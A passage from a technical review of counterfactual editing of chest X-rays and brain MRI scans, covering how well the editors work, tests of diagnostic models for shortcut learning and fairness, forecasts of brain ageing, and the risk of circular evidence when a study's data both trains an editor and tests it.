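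To check the edits, the team took 100 X-rays with no reported abnormality and added eight findings to each, one at a time, producing 800 images. Two readers, who did not know the prompts, each assessed 400 of them. They considered 93% realistic. This figure is probably too high, because the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison and an image counted as artificial only if a reader's free-text notes described it that way.

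Six of the findings usually appeared when requested:

| Requested finding | Present in the edit |
|---|---|
| Hernia | 99% |
| Lung mass | 99% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 97% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% |
| Enlarged heart | 92% |
| Pneumonia | 89% |
| Emphysema | 76% |
| Lung nodules | 70% |

The two readers disagreed about emphysema and nodules, and the researchers dropped both from the later experiments.

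The editor also added unrequested findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the edits meant to add edema, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes edema. But it also appeared in 35 to 50% of the edits for every other finding, including hernia and lung mass. Edema appeared in 46% of the edits meant to enlarge the heart.

Cooke and colleagues then tested four publicly available diagnostic models. Two came from the software library TorchXRayVision, and the other two were ElixrB and Ark+, both foundation models (large models trained for many tasks). They made six edited versions of each normal X-ray, each with one finding, and recorded how all of each model's outputs changed. They expressed each output as a percentile rank among the model's outputs for the whole collection.

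Adding one finding raised all four models' scores for other findings. Ark+ was affected least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. The researchers conclude that all four models probably use shortcuts, treating any abnormality as evidence of the others.

### How much of the rise is shortcut learning?

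Some of it was correct, because the editor adds an enlarged heart along with the edema in 92% of images, and a good model should report one in most of them.

The other combinations are harder to judge. The researchers report the median change, which isn't affected by large rises in a minority of images. Suppose a perfect model puts a normal heart at the 30th percentile and an enlarged one at the 95th. If 40% of the effusion edits also enlarge the heart, the average rise is 26 points, but the median rise is zero. A clear rise in the median therefore can't come only from the images in which the readers saw the extra finding. This favours the shortcut explanation, provided the readers caught nearly everything. If the editor enlarged most hearts too slightly for a reader to call them enlarged, a sensitive model could still respond.

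Hernia is a clearer case because an edit for edema is unlikely to add a hernia by accident, yet hernia scores also changed. But percentiles can mislead for rare findings. Only 0.3% of the X-rays in NIH-14, one of the collections used, have a hernia label, so a model should give nearly every X-ray a hernia probability close to zero. With thousands of probabilities so close together, a tiny increase can move an image up by dozens of percentiles without affecting the diagnosis.

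The editing process may also have raised the scores. The test compared real X-rays with images that had passed through the generator, which may leave a faint blur or haze. Both foundation models tended to report edema whatever finding the editor had added, and a slight haze across the lungs might explain this. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that changes invisible to human readers could affect the test. A simple control would be to run each normal X-ray through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest and measure how much the scores change.

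The four models responded differently to the same edits, so the edits can't fully explain the rise. Shortcut learning probably accounts for part of it, but the experiment can't show how much. Repeating the test with only the edits in which readers saw nothing but the requested finding would give a better estimate. So would using a more precise editor, such as Afaq and Raza's, which made unrequested changes in fewer than 1% of requests.

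### Retraining with RoentMod's edits

Cooke and colleagues also used edits to train a new model. They combined 65,315 real X-rays from 20,000 NIH-14 patients with 136,000 artificial ones. To make the artificial X-rays, the team generated normal chests with RoentGen, rather than starting from real patients' scans, and then used RoentMod to add one finding at a time.

The table compares the new model's AUC with that of the TorchXRayVision model trained on NIH-14. PadChest, a dataset from a Spanish hospital, was not used to train either model or the image generator.

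| | NIH-14, existing model | NIH-14, new model | PadChest, existing model | PadChest, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 93% | 96% | 89% | 91% |
| Edema | 77% | 96% | 78% | 81% |
| Pleural effusion | 89% | 94% | 84% | 85% |
| Pneumonia | 74% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| Hernia | 88% | 99% | 80% | 91% |
| Lung mass | 83% | 89% | 86% | 85% |

The new model scored 3 to 19 points higher than the existing model on NIH-14. On PadChest, it scored 1 to 11 points higher on five of the six findings and slightly lower on lung mass. The existing model may have trained on some of the NIH-14 test images, which would make the real gains there larger. Ark+, which was trained on several large collections, did better than the new model on every PadChest finding except hernia.

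The results don't show that the model improved because it lost its shortcuts. On NIH-14, the largest gains were for edema and hernia, the rarest of the six findings, labeled on 0.4% and 0.3% of its X-rays. Thousands of extra examples would help with those even if they did nothing about shortcuts. The generator had also learned from MIMIC-CXR, so its images contained information from a second hospital. To isolate the effect of editing, the researchers would need to train the same model on an equal number of artificial X-rays that were not edits.

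When the researchers repeated the stress test, the new model's scores for other findings largely matched how often readers had seen those findings in the edits. But the researchers had used the same rates as training labels. If readers saw an enlarged heart in, say, 40% of the effusion edits, every effusion edit got a label of 0.4 for "enlarged heart", whether or not the heart in that image was enlarged. The model could therefore score well on the test by reproducing its training labels on images from the same editor.

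The new model also had a new fault. When one finding was present, it tended to score a second one too low. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to training on images edited to add only one finding each. The model could therefore miss a finding in hospital patients who have several at once, as a patient with heart failure may have an enlarged heart, edema and an effusion. The researchers suggest adding several findings to each edited image or recalibrating the model's outputs.

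### Edits as extra training data

An alternative is to use edits to correct a known imbalance in the training data. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* tests this on CheXpert. The researchers selected training images with different levels of bias. At 90%, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion, so a classifier could do well in training by recognising sex. They trained an image generator on the same biased data and used it to make one artificial image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. They then trained an effusion classifier on both sets and tested it on unbiased real X-rays.

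They made the artificial images by editing real scans or by sampling new ones. For each approach, they set the other attributes independently, by statistical association, or with a causal graph. They also repeated the experiment with most of the labels hidden. The table shows the classifier's AUC, averaged over bias levels of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Added images | All labels available | 1% of labels available |
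|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| Edits, independent | 86.5% | 76.7% |
| Edits, by association | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Edits, causal graph | 87.1% | 79.1% |
| Sampled, independent | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| Sampled, by association | 86.8% | 80.6% |
| Sampled, causal graph | 86.4% | 81.0% |

With all the labels, no method improved the AUC by much more than a point. With few labels the gains were larger, and sampled images did better than edits. The researchers think this is because edits, though more realistic, resemble the scans they started from, so editing scans from a small set of labelled patients adds little variety. Using the causal graph was clearly better than ignoring the relationships between variables, but only about as good as using statistical associations, which requires no knowledge of what causes what.

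At a bias level of 100%, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion, no kind of added image raised the AUC above 53%. The generator's training data had no healthy women either, so it could not learn which differences between the men's and women's images were due to the fluid.

Retraining can remove a shortcut but barely change accuracy. Xing and colleagues' edits made a classifier much less sensitive to the X-ray view but raised its AUC by only one point.

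### When the causal graph is wrong

The same paper shows how much the causal method depends on its graph. The researchers used coloured digits whose rules they had written. In one set, the digit influences the background colour, which influences the foreground colour. Changing the background should therefore change the foreground but not the digit.

With the correct graph, the causal method changed the foreground colour and left the digit alone. Its new colours fitted the true rules about as well as those from the association method, with log-likelihoods of −0.66 and −0.65 (higher is better), but the association method also altered the digit. Holding everything else fixed gave −2.61, because the foreground kept its old colour.

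Reversing the arrows in the model removed this advantage, and the causal method then matched the worse of the other two methods on every measure. The reversed model treats the background as a cause of the digit and an effect of the foreground. Editing the background therefore changes the digit, which should stay the same, and leaves the foreground as it was, when it should change. The equivalent mistake with X-rays would be an arrow from effusion to age, so removing a patient's effusion could make her look younger. The paper advises that developers who are unsure of the graph may do better without a causal model.

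This was an extreme test, since a developer would rarely get every arrow backwards. The experiment didn't cover a more likely mistake, which is leaving out a variable such as severity of illness.

### Pairing a scan with its edit

Edits can also teach a model what to ignore. In contrastive learning, an encoder learns from unlabelled images by comparing pairs. Developers usually make two versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its brightness, and train the encoder to give them similar codes. For the codes z₁ and z₂ of two versions of one image, the loss is

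loss = −log [exp(sim(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z₁, z_k)/τ)]

Here sim measures how similar two codes are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch, including the matching version. The loss is low when the two versions have codes that are similar to each other and different from those of the other images.

Adjusting an image's brightness does not imitate a change of scanner well. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) therefore paired each real scan with an HVAE edit showing how it might have looked on a different scanner. They compared this with ordinary contrastive learning and with a version that used the same edits as separate, unpaired images.

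Pairing the edited images with their originals helped more than simply adding them to the training data. On mammograms, a simple classifier could identify the scanner from the codes with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 87% with unpaired edits and 68% with paired ones. Paired edits also improved pneumonia detection in PadChest with 3,249 labelled X-rays, raising the AUC over ordinary training by 2.5 points on one scanner and 0.6 on the other. The benefit was largest for scanners with few images and mostly disappeared when labels were plentiful.

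Training with edited images worked as well as ordinary training or better, even when only 49% of the edits passed as images from the requested scanner. Unrequested changes could do more harm than failed scanner changes, because the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between an original image and its edited version. If a scanner edit also removed a faint pneumonia, the encoder would learn to ignore faint pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues chose the HVAE partly because it preserves the rest of the image well.

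### How this compares with other synthetic images

Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) systematically reviewed 160 studies of artificial medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025 in a paper for *JMIR AI*. Adding such images to real training data improved the AUC by a median of 4.0% and accuracy by 4.3%. For models that outline structures, the median improvement in overlap was only 1.2%. Training on artificial images alone usually gave worse results than training on real ones.

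Most of RoentMod's gains on PadChest were below that median, as were its gains on CheXpert with all labels available. The comparison is loose because the review covers every kind of artificial image, and three quarters of the studies used GANs. The review's medians may also be too favourable. The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, and researchers are less likely to publish experiments where the extra images didn't help.

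### Fairness audits

To audit a diagnostic model for fairness, a researcher can edit a patient's apparent sex, age or race in a scan and check whether the model's diagnosis changes. Such audits draw on Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). Comparing two versions of the same patient's scan removes the differences between people that make small groups hard to study. The auditor also doesn't need to know the patient's true diagnosis, only whether the model's diagnosis changes.

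In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) audited effusion classifiers by editing each X-ray to show the patient as each sex at eight ages from 20 to 90, which gave 16 versions per patient. One of their measures is the flip rate, the share of edited versions for which the classifier's yes-or-no answer differs from its answer for the original.

To see whether the audit could detect bias, researchers built classifiers with known faults. In one set, they raised the effusion score of every woman by a fixed amount. A score of 50% might become 73%, so more healthy women would get a false alarm. The usual check, which compares AUCs for men and women, can't detect this because the order of the scores within each sex stays the same. The average error across the edited versions rose with the size of the bias in an average of 8.66 out of 9 comparisons, against 6.33 for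 the error on the original images alone.

The flip rate is harder to interpret. For classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, it was 14.3% without any added bias. Removing about 95% of the men with an effusion and the healthy women from the training data raised it only to 15.8%, and the strongest age bias raised it to 17.4%. So most of the flips occurred even without added bias. The ordinary classifier may depend that much on age and sex, or the edits may have changed the effusion. Making a 60-year-old look 20 is a large edit that could easily alter the fluid too. An auditor can therefore use the flip rate to rank classifiers, but shouldn't read 14.3% as the share of diagnoses that depend on demographics. Ibrahim and colleagues say developers should also validate the generator and test on outside data.

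An audit can also miss bias, especially racial bias. Xia and colleagues' race edits reproduced only some of the differences between groups, so a classifier that relies on the other differences would pass the audit. Attribute amplification can instead make a fair classifier look biased.

### Reducing the gaps

Adding edited images to the training data can narrow the differences between groups, though usually not by much. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* trained classifiers on biased CheXpert data with 10% of the labels and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. Edits that followed the causal graph reduced the performance gap between the sexes from 2.1 to 1.9 points and the AUC gap between age groups from 8.7 to 6.7. Edits that followed statistical association reduced the age gap only to 7.7, probably because they also changed patients' ages, which strengthened the link between age and disease.

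Roschewitz and colleagues paired X-rays with versions edited to show the other sex. With 1,381 labelled X-rays from CheXpert, this pairing raised the AUC for detecting pneumonia in women by 5 points. In another collection, the performance gap between women and men narrowed partly because the model got slightly worse for men, which does not improve care.

Another approach is to edit demographic traits out of the X-ray before the diagnostic model receives it. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), this narrowed the AUC gap between the sexes from 3.1 to 2.6 points and left the age gap unchanged. The paper proposes showing clinicians the edited X-ray beside the original. That would make the method easier to inspect, but the half-point improvement is small given the risk of showing an altered image of the patient to the person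 making the diagnosis.

### What RoentGen-v2 adds

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) presents RoentGen-v2, a successor to the generator behind RoentMod. Its prompts include the patient's age, race and sex as well as the findings. It generates X-rays from scratch, so it can't show how a model would treat the same patient differently, but it can fill gaps in the training data. The team took the findings from each real report and requested X-rays showing them in both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. This produced 565,154 images, including 155,653 of Black patients, compared with 13,685 in the real training set.

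This largely breaks the link between race or sex and disease in the artificial data. It does little to weaken the link between age and disease, because the researchers kept each requested age within five years of the original patient's.

In one study, mixing artificial X-rays with real ones during training raised the AUC by an average of 2.7% across five test collections. Training on the artificial images first and then on the real ones raised it by 6.5%. With the second method, a model needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000 real ones alone.

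The effect on fairness was mixed. The researchers compared how often the model wrongly reported "no finding" in ill patients from different groups. Across combinations of sex and race, the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 26 to 21 points on MIMIC-CXR and from 12.3 to 9.9 on CheXpert. The gap in AUC between the same groups didn't change on MIMIC-CXR, and on PadChest the gap between combinations of sex and age grew from 29.5 to 31.5 points. Since the artificial set was more than eight times as large as the real one, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from balance and how much from more images.

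Race was the hardest attribute to control. The program checked every image with attribute predictors and discarded a prompt after repeated failures. This removed 9.4% of the prompts, nearly all because the predicted race did not match the requested one. The remaining images are those in which the predictor recognises race, so they may leave out patients whose X-rays look less typical of their group. Even before this filtering, the predictor identified race correctly in 98% of generated images, compared with 95% of real ones, which suggests that the generator exaggerates features associated with race.

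## Studying ageing and disease in brain MRI

Researchers also want to use edited scans to study the brain itself. They usually study a disease's effect on the brain by comparing a group of patients with a group of healthy people, which gives an average effect. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, note that the group methods popular since the 1990s could not capture how a disease affects one individual.

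An edited MRI might show how a disease has changed a particular person's brain. If a model could show the brain of a 75-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease as it would look at the same age without the disease, subtracting one image from the other would give a map of the disease's effects, because his age, sex and individual anatomy would cancel out. Changing his age and keeping his diagnosis would give a map of ageing instead. In multiple sclerosis, which leaves bright spots called lesions on FLAIR scans, researchers want to see the same brain with more or fewer lesions. These comparisons are useful only if the edit changes nothing except the intended feature.

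### Separating age from Alzheimer's disease

Age and Alzheimer's disease are hard to separate because both shrink brain tissue and enlarge the ventricles. The ventricles normally grow by 1.8% a year, or roughly 20% in ten years. Suppose Alzheimer's disease has enlarged a 75-year-old man's ventricles by the same amount. A model that relies only on ventricle size can't distinguish him from a healthy 85-year-old, so a request to remove the disease might just make his brain look younger. The hippocampus helps distinguish disease from ageing because the disease damages it early, but healthy ageing shrinks it too.

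The diagnostic labels also make normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease harder to tell apart. *Progression as Latent Drift* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that patients may have lost substantial tissue by the time they have symptoms. Some ADNI volunteers with normal cognition are therefore probably in the early stages of the disease, and a model that learns normal ageing from them also learns some of the disease's effects. Some volunteers diagnosed with dementia had no amyloid. Both errors make the two groups look more alike, so a model trained on them will tend to understate the effects of the disease.

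Checking an age edit runs into the same problem. *BrainPath* (2025) uses a network that estimates the number of years between two scans, which avoids the three- or four-year error common in estimating age from a single scan. But an edit that widened the ventricles the way Alzheimer's disease does might well pass this check.

### Six models on whole brains

Many causal models edit only one slice of the brain. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* adapted six models to edit the whole volume. The researchers used 4,578 T1-weighted scans of 1,511 ADNI participants aged 55 to 96, and held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested the models on 582 scans of 106 people aged 12 to 28 from NCANDA, an American study of alcohol and adolescent development.

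Every request was to change the volume of one of seven regions: the ventricles, the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, the cingulate cortex or the insula. SynthSeg, a program that outlines brain structures, then measured the edited brain. The researchers scaled each region's volumes to between −1 and 1.

Three of the models are autoencoders: a plain VAE, an HVAE, and VAE-GLM, which separates the effect of each region's volume within the code. The others are a plain GAN with an added encoder, a version of that GAN with a fine-tuned encoder, and HA-GAN, which generates a small image and then enlarges it. In the table, similarity measures how closely the model's output matches the original scan when no change is requested (1 is identical). The errors are averages over the seven regions.

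| | Similarity, 1 pass | Similarity, 10 passes | FID | Error in edited region, ADNI | Error in edited region, NCANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.03 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| VAE-GLM | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| VAE | 0.750 | 0.680 | 9.1 | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| HA-GAN | 0.551 | 0.552 | 8.1 | 0.054 | 0.136 |
| GAN | 0.293 | 0.063 | 70.9 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Fine-tuned GAN | 0.283 | 0.044 | 51.9 | 0.116 | 0.124 |

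When asked to change nothing, the HVAE returned the original scan almost perfectly, even after ten passes. This result is less impressive if the model carries over each pixel's leftover noise, as the original HVAE does, because the method then guarantees that an unedited scan is reproduced.

The plain VAE was more than twice as accurate as the HVAE at giving a region the requested volume, but its images were blurred and had lost fine anatomy. Both results probably occur because the VAE keeps so little of the original scan that its decoder has to rely on the volumes it receives, whereas the HVAE keeps enough of the scan for information about the old volume to interfere with the edit.

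The VAE was much less accurate on young people's brains. Its error for the ventricles rose from 0.028 on ADNI to 0.488 on NCANDA, about a quarter of the scale. It was trained only on people over 55, whose ventricles are much larger. The HVAE's error for the ventricles was 0.082 on both datasets. A researcher who chose a model by its accuracy on ADNI would have picked the one that was least accurate on the younger brains.

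### Changes outside the edited region

The researchers conclude that all six models failed to preserve the regions they were supposed to leave alone, but their error figures are hard to accept as measurements of change. After an edit to the frontal lobe, they report similar errors in the insula for the HVAE (7.1), which hardly disturbs a scan, and the plain GAN (6.7), which redraws the whole brain. Both errors are also more than three times the full range of the scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

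The errors also vary with the relative sizes of the regions. They are largest when the edit changes the large frontal lobe and the small insula is measured, and smallest between the parietal and temporal lobes, which are similar in size. The most likely explanation is that the calculation compared the volume of one region with that of another. This would also explain why the GANs appear to preserve other regions slightly better than the autoencoders.

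The difference images are better evidence. In the examples, enlarging the frontal lobe slightly changed the parietal lobes and the ventricles, shrinking the parietal lobe enlarged the frontal lobe, and editing the insula shrank the cortex next to it. So the models seem to change regions other than the one being edited, but these figures don't show by how much.

Such a change isn't always an error, because an adult's skull has a fixed volume. If an edit adds 10 mL to the frontal lobe, something else must shrink by 10 mL. The causal graph has an arrow from each of the seven volumes to the image but none between the volumes, so changing one shouldn't change the others. The graph omits white matter and the fluid around the brain, so a model could take the 10 mL from there and leave the other six regions unchanged. An edit that shrinks the parietal lobe instead violates the graph, but the resulting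 brain may still be anatomically possible.

Regions also shrink together because they share causes, such as age and Alzheimer's disease, which the graph omits. Editing one region should not alter another just because they share a cause. But the ventricles widen in old age largely because the tissue around them disappears. A graph that included this effect would have arrows from the lobes to the ventricles, and an edit that shrank the temporal lobe should then widen the ventricles. Under the present graph, that widening counts as an error. The researchers suspect that current causal models represent the dependencies between regions poorly.

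### Lesions and dementia from a prompt

*Imagining Alternatives* uses text prompts to specify changes to a scan. The researchers sorted 7,107 FLAIR scans from ten multiple sclerosis clinical trials into three groups by total lesion volume (up to 10 mL, 10 to 25 mL, and more than 25 mL). They trained separate models on 1,874 ADNI scans labelled "normal", "mild cognitive impairment" or "Alzheimer's disease".

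The program makes a pair of images by starting twice from the same random noise, once with a prompt for a low lesion load and once with a prompt for a high one. The two images look like scans of the same person, but they don't show a real patient. The researchers present editing real patients' scans as the next step, which is hard because the program would first have to find the noise that reproduces a given patient's brain.

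In images edited by the model that best preserved the rest of the brain, a classifier found the requested lesion load 95% of the time, but the requested cognitive state only 71% of the time. The gap may be partly because lesions are bright spots in darker tissue, while Alzheimer's disease slightly changes the shape of the whole brain. The classifier was also less reliable for Alzheimer's disease on real scans, so it may have misjudged some successful edits.

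The researchers then varied the guidance scale for a faster model on the multiple sclerosis scans:

| Guidance scale | Requested lesion load found | Similarity to the starting image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.1% | 0.985 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 0.926 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.898 |

At scales of 2 and 3, the classifier does better than the 96.5% it achieved on real scans, which suggests that the images exaggerate the lesions. The rest of the brain also differs more from the starting image. The prompt doesn't specify where the lesions should be or what else should stay the same. Patients with many lesions have often lost brain tissue too, so the model may add tissue loss along with the lesions, and the difference map would then mix the two.

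### Forecasts and real follow-up scans

Researchers can compare a forecast with a real image by scanning the person again. In *Forecasting Future Anatomies*, Farki, Moradi and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to predict a person's map of grey matter two years ahead. The best predictions had a similarity of 0.99 to the actual later map, but the brain changes so little in two years that a copy of the first scan would also look very similar to the second. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was at most 0.253.

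Feng and colleagues explain why networks tend to produce such copies. They write the later scan as a sum:

later scan = first scan + disease change + noise

Over one year, changes caused by disease may account for less than 1% of the variance in the scan. A network trained to predict the whole later scan can remove most of its error by reproducing the first, so training does little to make it learn the rest. Training it to predict only the difference between the scans avoids this, but noise makes up much of that difference. Latent Drift therefore compresses both scans, subtracts one from the other and rounds the result to fixed steps. With a step of 1, a difference of 0.3 becomes 0 and a difference of 1.4 becomes 1. Rounding can remove the noise and keep the disease changes only if those changes are larger than the noise, and any smaller ones are lost.

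A classifier for Alzheimer's disease correctly identified the patient's later diagnosis from 88.3% of Latent Drift's forecasts, compared with 82.8% for an earlier model, Brain Latent Progression (BrLP). On real scans, the classifier was right just over 91% of the time.

Shiferaw, Farki and colleagues (2026), in *Covariate-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion for Multi-Horizon 3D Brain MRI Prediction*, also predict the difference, for any period from two to ten years. The correlation with the actual change was 0.478 on ADNI and 0.450 on AIBL, an Australian study that they had not used for training. It rose from 0.444 at two years to 0.582 at ten, when there is more change to predict. (Farki and colleagues worked with smoothed maps at a much lower resolution, so their 0.253 isn't directly comparable.)

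Some of this correlation may come from noise rather than ageing or disease. The actual change is the second scan minus the first, so random noise in the first scan appears in it with the opposite sign. A network given the first scan can therefore predict part of the "change" just by smoothing that noise away. Consistent with this, when Shiferaw and colleagues withheld the person's age, diagnosis, genetic risk and even the number of years to forecast, the correlation fell only from 0.478 to 0.461. The number of years should mostly affect the overall size of the change, which a correlation ignores, but the small drop still suggests that the model makes little use of information about the person besides the scan.

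### How large the errors are

The volumes of brain regions are easier to interpret. *Brain Latent Progression* (Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì, 2025) describes BrLP, which has three main parts: a statistical model that forecasts the volumes of several brain regions, a diffusion model that generates a brain image with those volumes, and a network that conditions the image on the patient's first scan. BrLP generates the image up to 64 times with different noise and averages the results.

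The researchers worked with 11,730 scans of 2,805 people, and tested BrLP on some of them and on 962 others from a separate study. For people with normal cognition in the first test, the average error in the volume of the lateral ventricles was 0.175% of brain volume, or about 1.9 mL in a brain of 1,100 mL. Ventricles of 40 mL that grow by 1.8% a year would gain about 3.2 mL over 4.3 years, the average interval between visits. The error is therefore more than half of the change that BrLP has to predict for a healthy person. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, the error was 0.364%, about twice as large, and the researchers think that BrLP underestimates how fast these patients' brains change.

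Two later papers compare BrLP with other models on ADNI. *Multimodal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Models for Spatiotemporal Brain MRI Forecasting* (Scardace, Ingala and colleagues, 2026) presents MC-LDM, which adds estimates of future dementia severity and of tau, another protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. *ProgFormer* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that works on the scan without compressing it first. All three papers tested CounterSynth, an editor that warps the patient's scan to match a new age or diagnosis. The table shows the errors for forecasts from a single scan. The first two rows give the error for the lateral ventricles as a percentage of brain volume, and the third gives an average over five structures.

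| Tested by | BrLP | CounterSynth | TADM-3D | The paper's own new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puglisi and colleagues | 0.248 | 0.310 | not tested | BrLP |
| Scardace and colleagues | 0.407 | 0.509 | 0.417 | 0.291 (MC-LDM) |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.280 | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.230 (ProgFormer) |

In every row, the paper's own new model has the lowest error, but the order of the older models varies. TADM-3D's forecasts scored 0.57 for similarity to the real ADNI scans in Scardace and colleagues' test and 0.93 in Ding and colleagues'. At least one team probably ran it under unsuitable conditions. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which model is best, and ProgFormer's lead over CounterSynth is tiny.

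CounterSynth's score is also weak evidence of its quality as an editor because, as Farki and colleagues point out, the model was not trained to reproduce a person's true future scan.

Two other design choices affect what a forecast means. *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling* (2026) gives its model the diagnosis from the later visit, which a doctor making a real forecast wouldn't have. Scardace and colleagues treat the future as a range of possible outcomes, because treatment, lifestyle and other illnesses also affect the brain, but they average eight forecasts into one image. If a patient may or may not develop dementia, the average could show a brain halfway between the two outcomes, which is less likely than either.

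Earlier scans of the same person can help because they show how fast that person's brain has been changing. On ADNI, ProgFormer used several earlier scans and had a volume error of 0.192, compared with 0.236 for the best single-scan model. On OASIS, another ageing study, the extra scans made no difference to the volume error.

### What a follow-up scan cannot show

For the man of 75 with Alzheimer's disease, a researcher could ask for three different images:

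- his brain at 80
- his brain at 80 if the disease had stopped when he was 75
- his brain at 75 if he had never had the disease

A scan taken five years later can check a prediction of how a patient's brain will look by then. Such a prediction is enough for some purposes, such as choosing drug trial participants whose brains are likely to change measurably during the trial. The scan can't check an image of how the patient's brain would look if the disease had stopped, because the disease will have continued. A trial of a drug that halts the disease could show whether such images are right on average, but not whether a particular patient's image is right.

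An experiment by Puglisi and colleagues bears on the second image. They gave BrLP a false diagnosis of normal cognition for patients with Alzheimer's disease, and compared its forecasts with the patients' real later scans. In forecasts from a single scan, the error for the hippocampus rose from 0.031% to 0.035% of brain volume. The error for the ventricles rose from 0.372% to 0.382%, which was not a significant increase. A wrong diagnosis should make the forecasts worse, but it made them only slightly worse. The diagnosis therefore probably has little influence on BrLP's forecasts, and a map made by changing it would show too little of the disease's effect. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the healthy versions were right, because the only scans available for comparison were of patients who stayed ill.

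The third image, which researchers need to map everything the disease has done, is harder to obtain. Suppose the average hippocampal volume at the man's age is 7 mL in healthy people and 6 mL in patients, with the same spread in both groups. His is 7 mL. A model that preserves rank will give him 8 mL without the disease, so his map will show a loss of 1 mL. But the disease may not have affected his hippocampus, in which case its volume would have been 7 mL anyway. Both accounts can fit the data from the two groups, and no later scan of him can show which is correct.

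Some methods apply group-average changes by design. The method in *Synthesizing Individualized Aging Brains in Health and Disease* (2025) learns how brains change in healthy and diseased groups, then transfers those changes to one person's anatomy. The edited scan keeps that person's brain folds and skull, but the disease effect it shows is learned from other people.

Researchers could partly check these edits using people who join a study healthy and develop dementia years later. A model could edit the later scan to remove the disease and restore the earlier age, and researchers could compare the result with the scan taken when the person joined. However, the early scan may already contain damage that had not yet caused symptoms, and the comparison tests both edits together, so it can't show which one caused an error. Identical twins would provide another comparison when only one has the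 disease, although even their brains differ.

### Reproducing a known disease effect

Another approach is to test whether edited scans show the effects that researchers have already found in real patients. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* does this for alcohol use disorder, using a model called PCGM. The disorder thins parts of the cortex too subtly for anyone to see on a scan.

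The difficulty is that a diffusion model told only to add a disease can easily miss such a small change. PCGM therefore works out in advance which voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan) should change:

1. SynthSeg outlines the regions of the cortex on the real scan and measures their volumes.
2. A causal model built from normalising flows computes what each volume would be under the new diagnosis.
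3. A mask generator redraws each region's outline to match the new volume. Disease of this kind moves the border between cortex and fluid but not the border between cortex and white matter, so the generator changes only the outer one.
4. An encoder compresses the real scan. It treats the slices like the frames of a video, which helps it keep neighbouring slices consistent.
5. The program inverts the diffusion process to a partly noisy version of the scan, then removes the noise under the new diagnosis, with the new outlines as a guide.
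6. A second diffusion model, used as the decoder, turns the result into a full-resolution scan.

For example, if the frontal region has 10,000 voxels and the causal model predicts 9,800, the generator removes the 200 voxels along the region's outer border that are most likely to be fluid.

The team trained the image-generating parts on healthy people from ADNI and NCANDA. The comparison of ventricle growth with later scans used a version without the masks or the causal model, so it doesn't test the complete method.

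For the disease test, the researchers used scans of 222 people with alcohol use disorder and 199 without. Sullivan and colleagues had reported in 2018 that, of six cortical regions, all but the occipital lobe differed between these groups. The researchers edited each person's scan to match the opposite diagnosis and measured the edited brains. PCGM reproduced all six results. Without the causal model and the masks, the same diffusion model reproduced four, but one when the researchers compared real controls with controls edited to have the disorder. TUMSyn, a text-guided model, reproduced three, and one in that same comparison of controls.

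### The circularity problem

PCGM's success is much weaker evidence about alcohol than it seems, because its causal model learned the effect from the same cohort. The researchers divided the 421 people into five groups and, for each group, trained the causal model on the other four, so that it couldn't memorise the person it edits. But people with the disorder have smaller frontal lobes in all five groups, so the causal model still learns to make the frontal lobe smaller. The mask generator then moves the outline, and the diffusion model draws a smaller lobe. Measuring the lobe in the edited image therefore recovers the size that the causal model set.

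The experiment does test how well each model draws a known effect. PCGM kept the effect of the diagnosis in the image, while the versions without masks lost much of it. This is a real technical result, because an editor that can't draw a known effect is no use for studying unknown ones.

This circularity would do more harm if someone used edited scans to look for a new biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease. Suppose that, by chance, the patients in a small study have slightly smaller insulas than the controls. A model trained on that study will shrink the insula whenever it adds the disease. A researcher who compares the edited scans with the originals will find a smaller insula in person after person, which will look like a consistent effect of the disease.

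Statistical tests on the edited scans will make the disease's effect look even stronger. Each person appears with and without the disease, so the differences between people, which normally hide a small effect, cancel out. Researchers can also generate as many pairs as they like. Ten thousand edited scans from a model trained on 421 people can give a very small p-value, but they contain no more evidence about the disease than the data from those 421 people.

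An assumption can enter the same way without any data. If a developer draws a causal arrow from a disease to one brain region but not to another, the edited brains will show an effect in the first region and, if the model works as intended, none in the second. Both results follow from the developer's assumption, so neither is a discovery about the disease.

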